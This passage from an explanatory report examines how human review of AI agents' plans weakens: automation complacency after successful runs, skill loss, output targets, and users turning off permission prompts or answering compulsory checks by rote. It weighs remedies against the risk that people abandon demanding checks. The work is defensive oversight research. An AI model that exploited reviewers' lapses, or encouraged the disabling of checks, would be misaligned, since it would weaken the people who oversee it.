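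Visible failures may restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people. If the pattern holds, small reminders throughout the year would do more than a yearly training day with examples of bad plans, which would have little effect.

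Practice without the tool is the most direct response to skill loss. A purchasing manager could draft one order in 20 from scratch, then compare it with the software's. This would keep the manager in practice and provide an independent check on that order. In the colonoscopy study, doctors continued to perform some examinations without AI, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell. This suggests that they may have lost skill, but the study did not test whether practice prevents such a loss or how much practice would be enough.

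Practice is especially important for people who never learned to do the work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit".

Output targets can undo all of these remedies, because a reviewer who stops to examine a suspicious plan falls behind. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets, reward careful review and bar people from approving plans they stand to gain from. They cite no experiment that isolates the effect, but people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when they were in a hurry or thought the task unimportant. An organisation without targets still has to control costs, which it can do by sending fewer plans for review or hiring more reviewers.

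### When people switch the check off

Most of these remedies make review slower or more demanding, and people may respond by avoiding it. Many users of coding agents have already turned off permission prompts. Ghosh and colleagues note that people in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective designs frustrating. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

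A stricter check can therefore catch fewer faults in total:

faults stopped = share of plans that go through the check × catch rate

Suppose a demanding check catches 60% of faults, but users leave it on for only 40% of their plans, so it stops 24% of all faults. A lighter check that catches 35% and stays on for 90% of plans stops about 32%. These figures are invented, but an organisation could measure what share of faults each of its own checks catches and how often users leave it on.

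Reviewers can complete a compulsory check without thinking. If they must name an assumption behind every plan, they may soon paste in the same sentence each time. The question in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment worked without adding to participants' mental load, but they answered it for only five tasks in a session of about an hour, and it may not work as well after hundreds of plans.

The objection is strongest against adding friction everywhere. Users have less reason to switch off a demanding check if the organisation requires it only for the few plans that could do serious damage and lets them choose their own settings for the rest.
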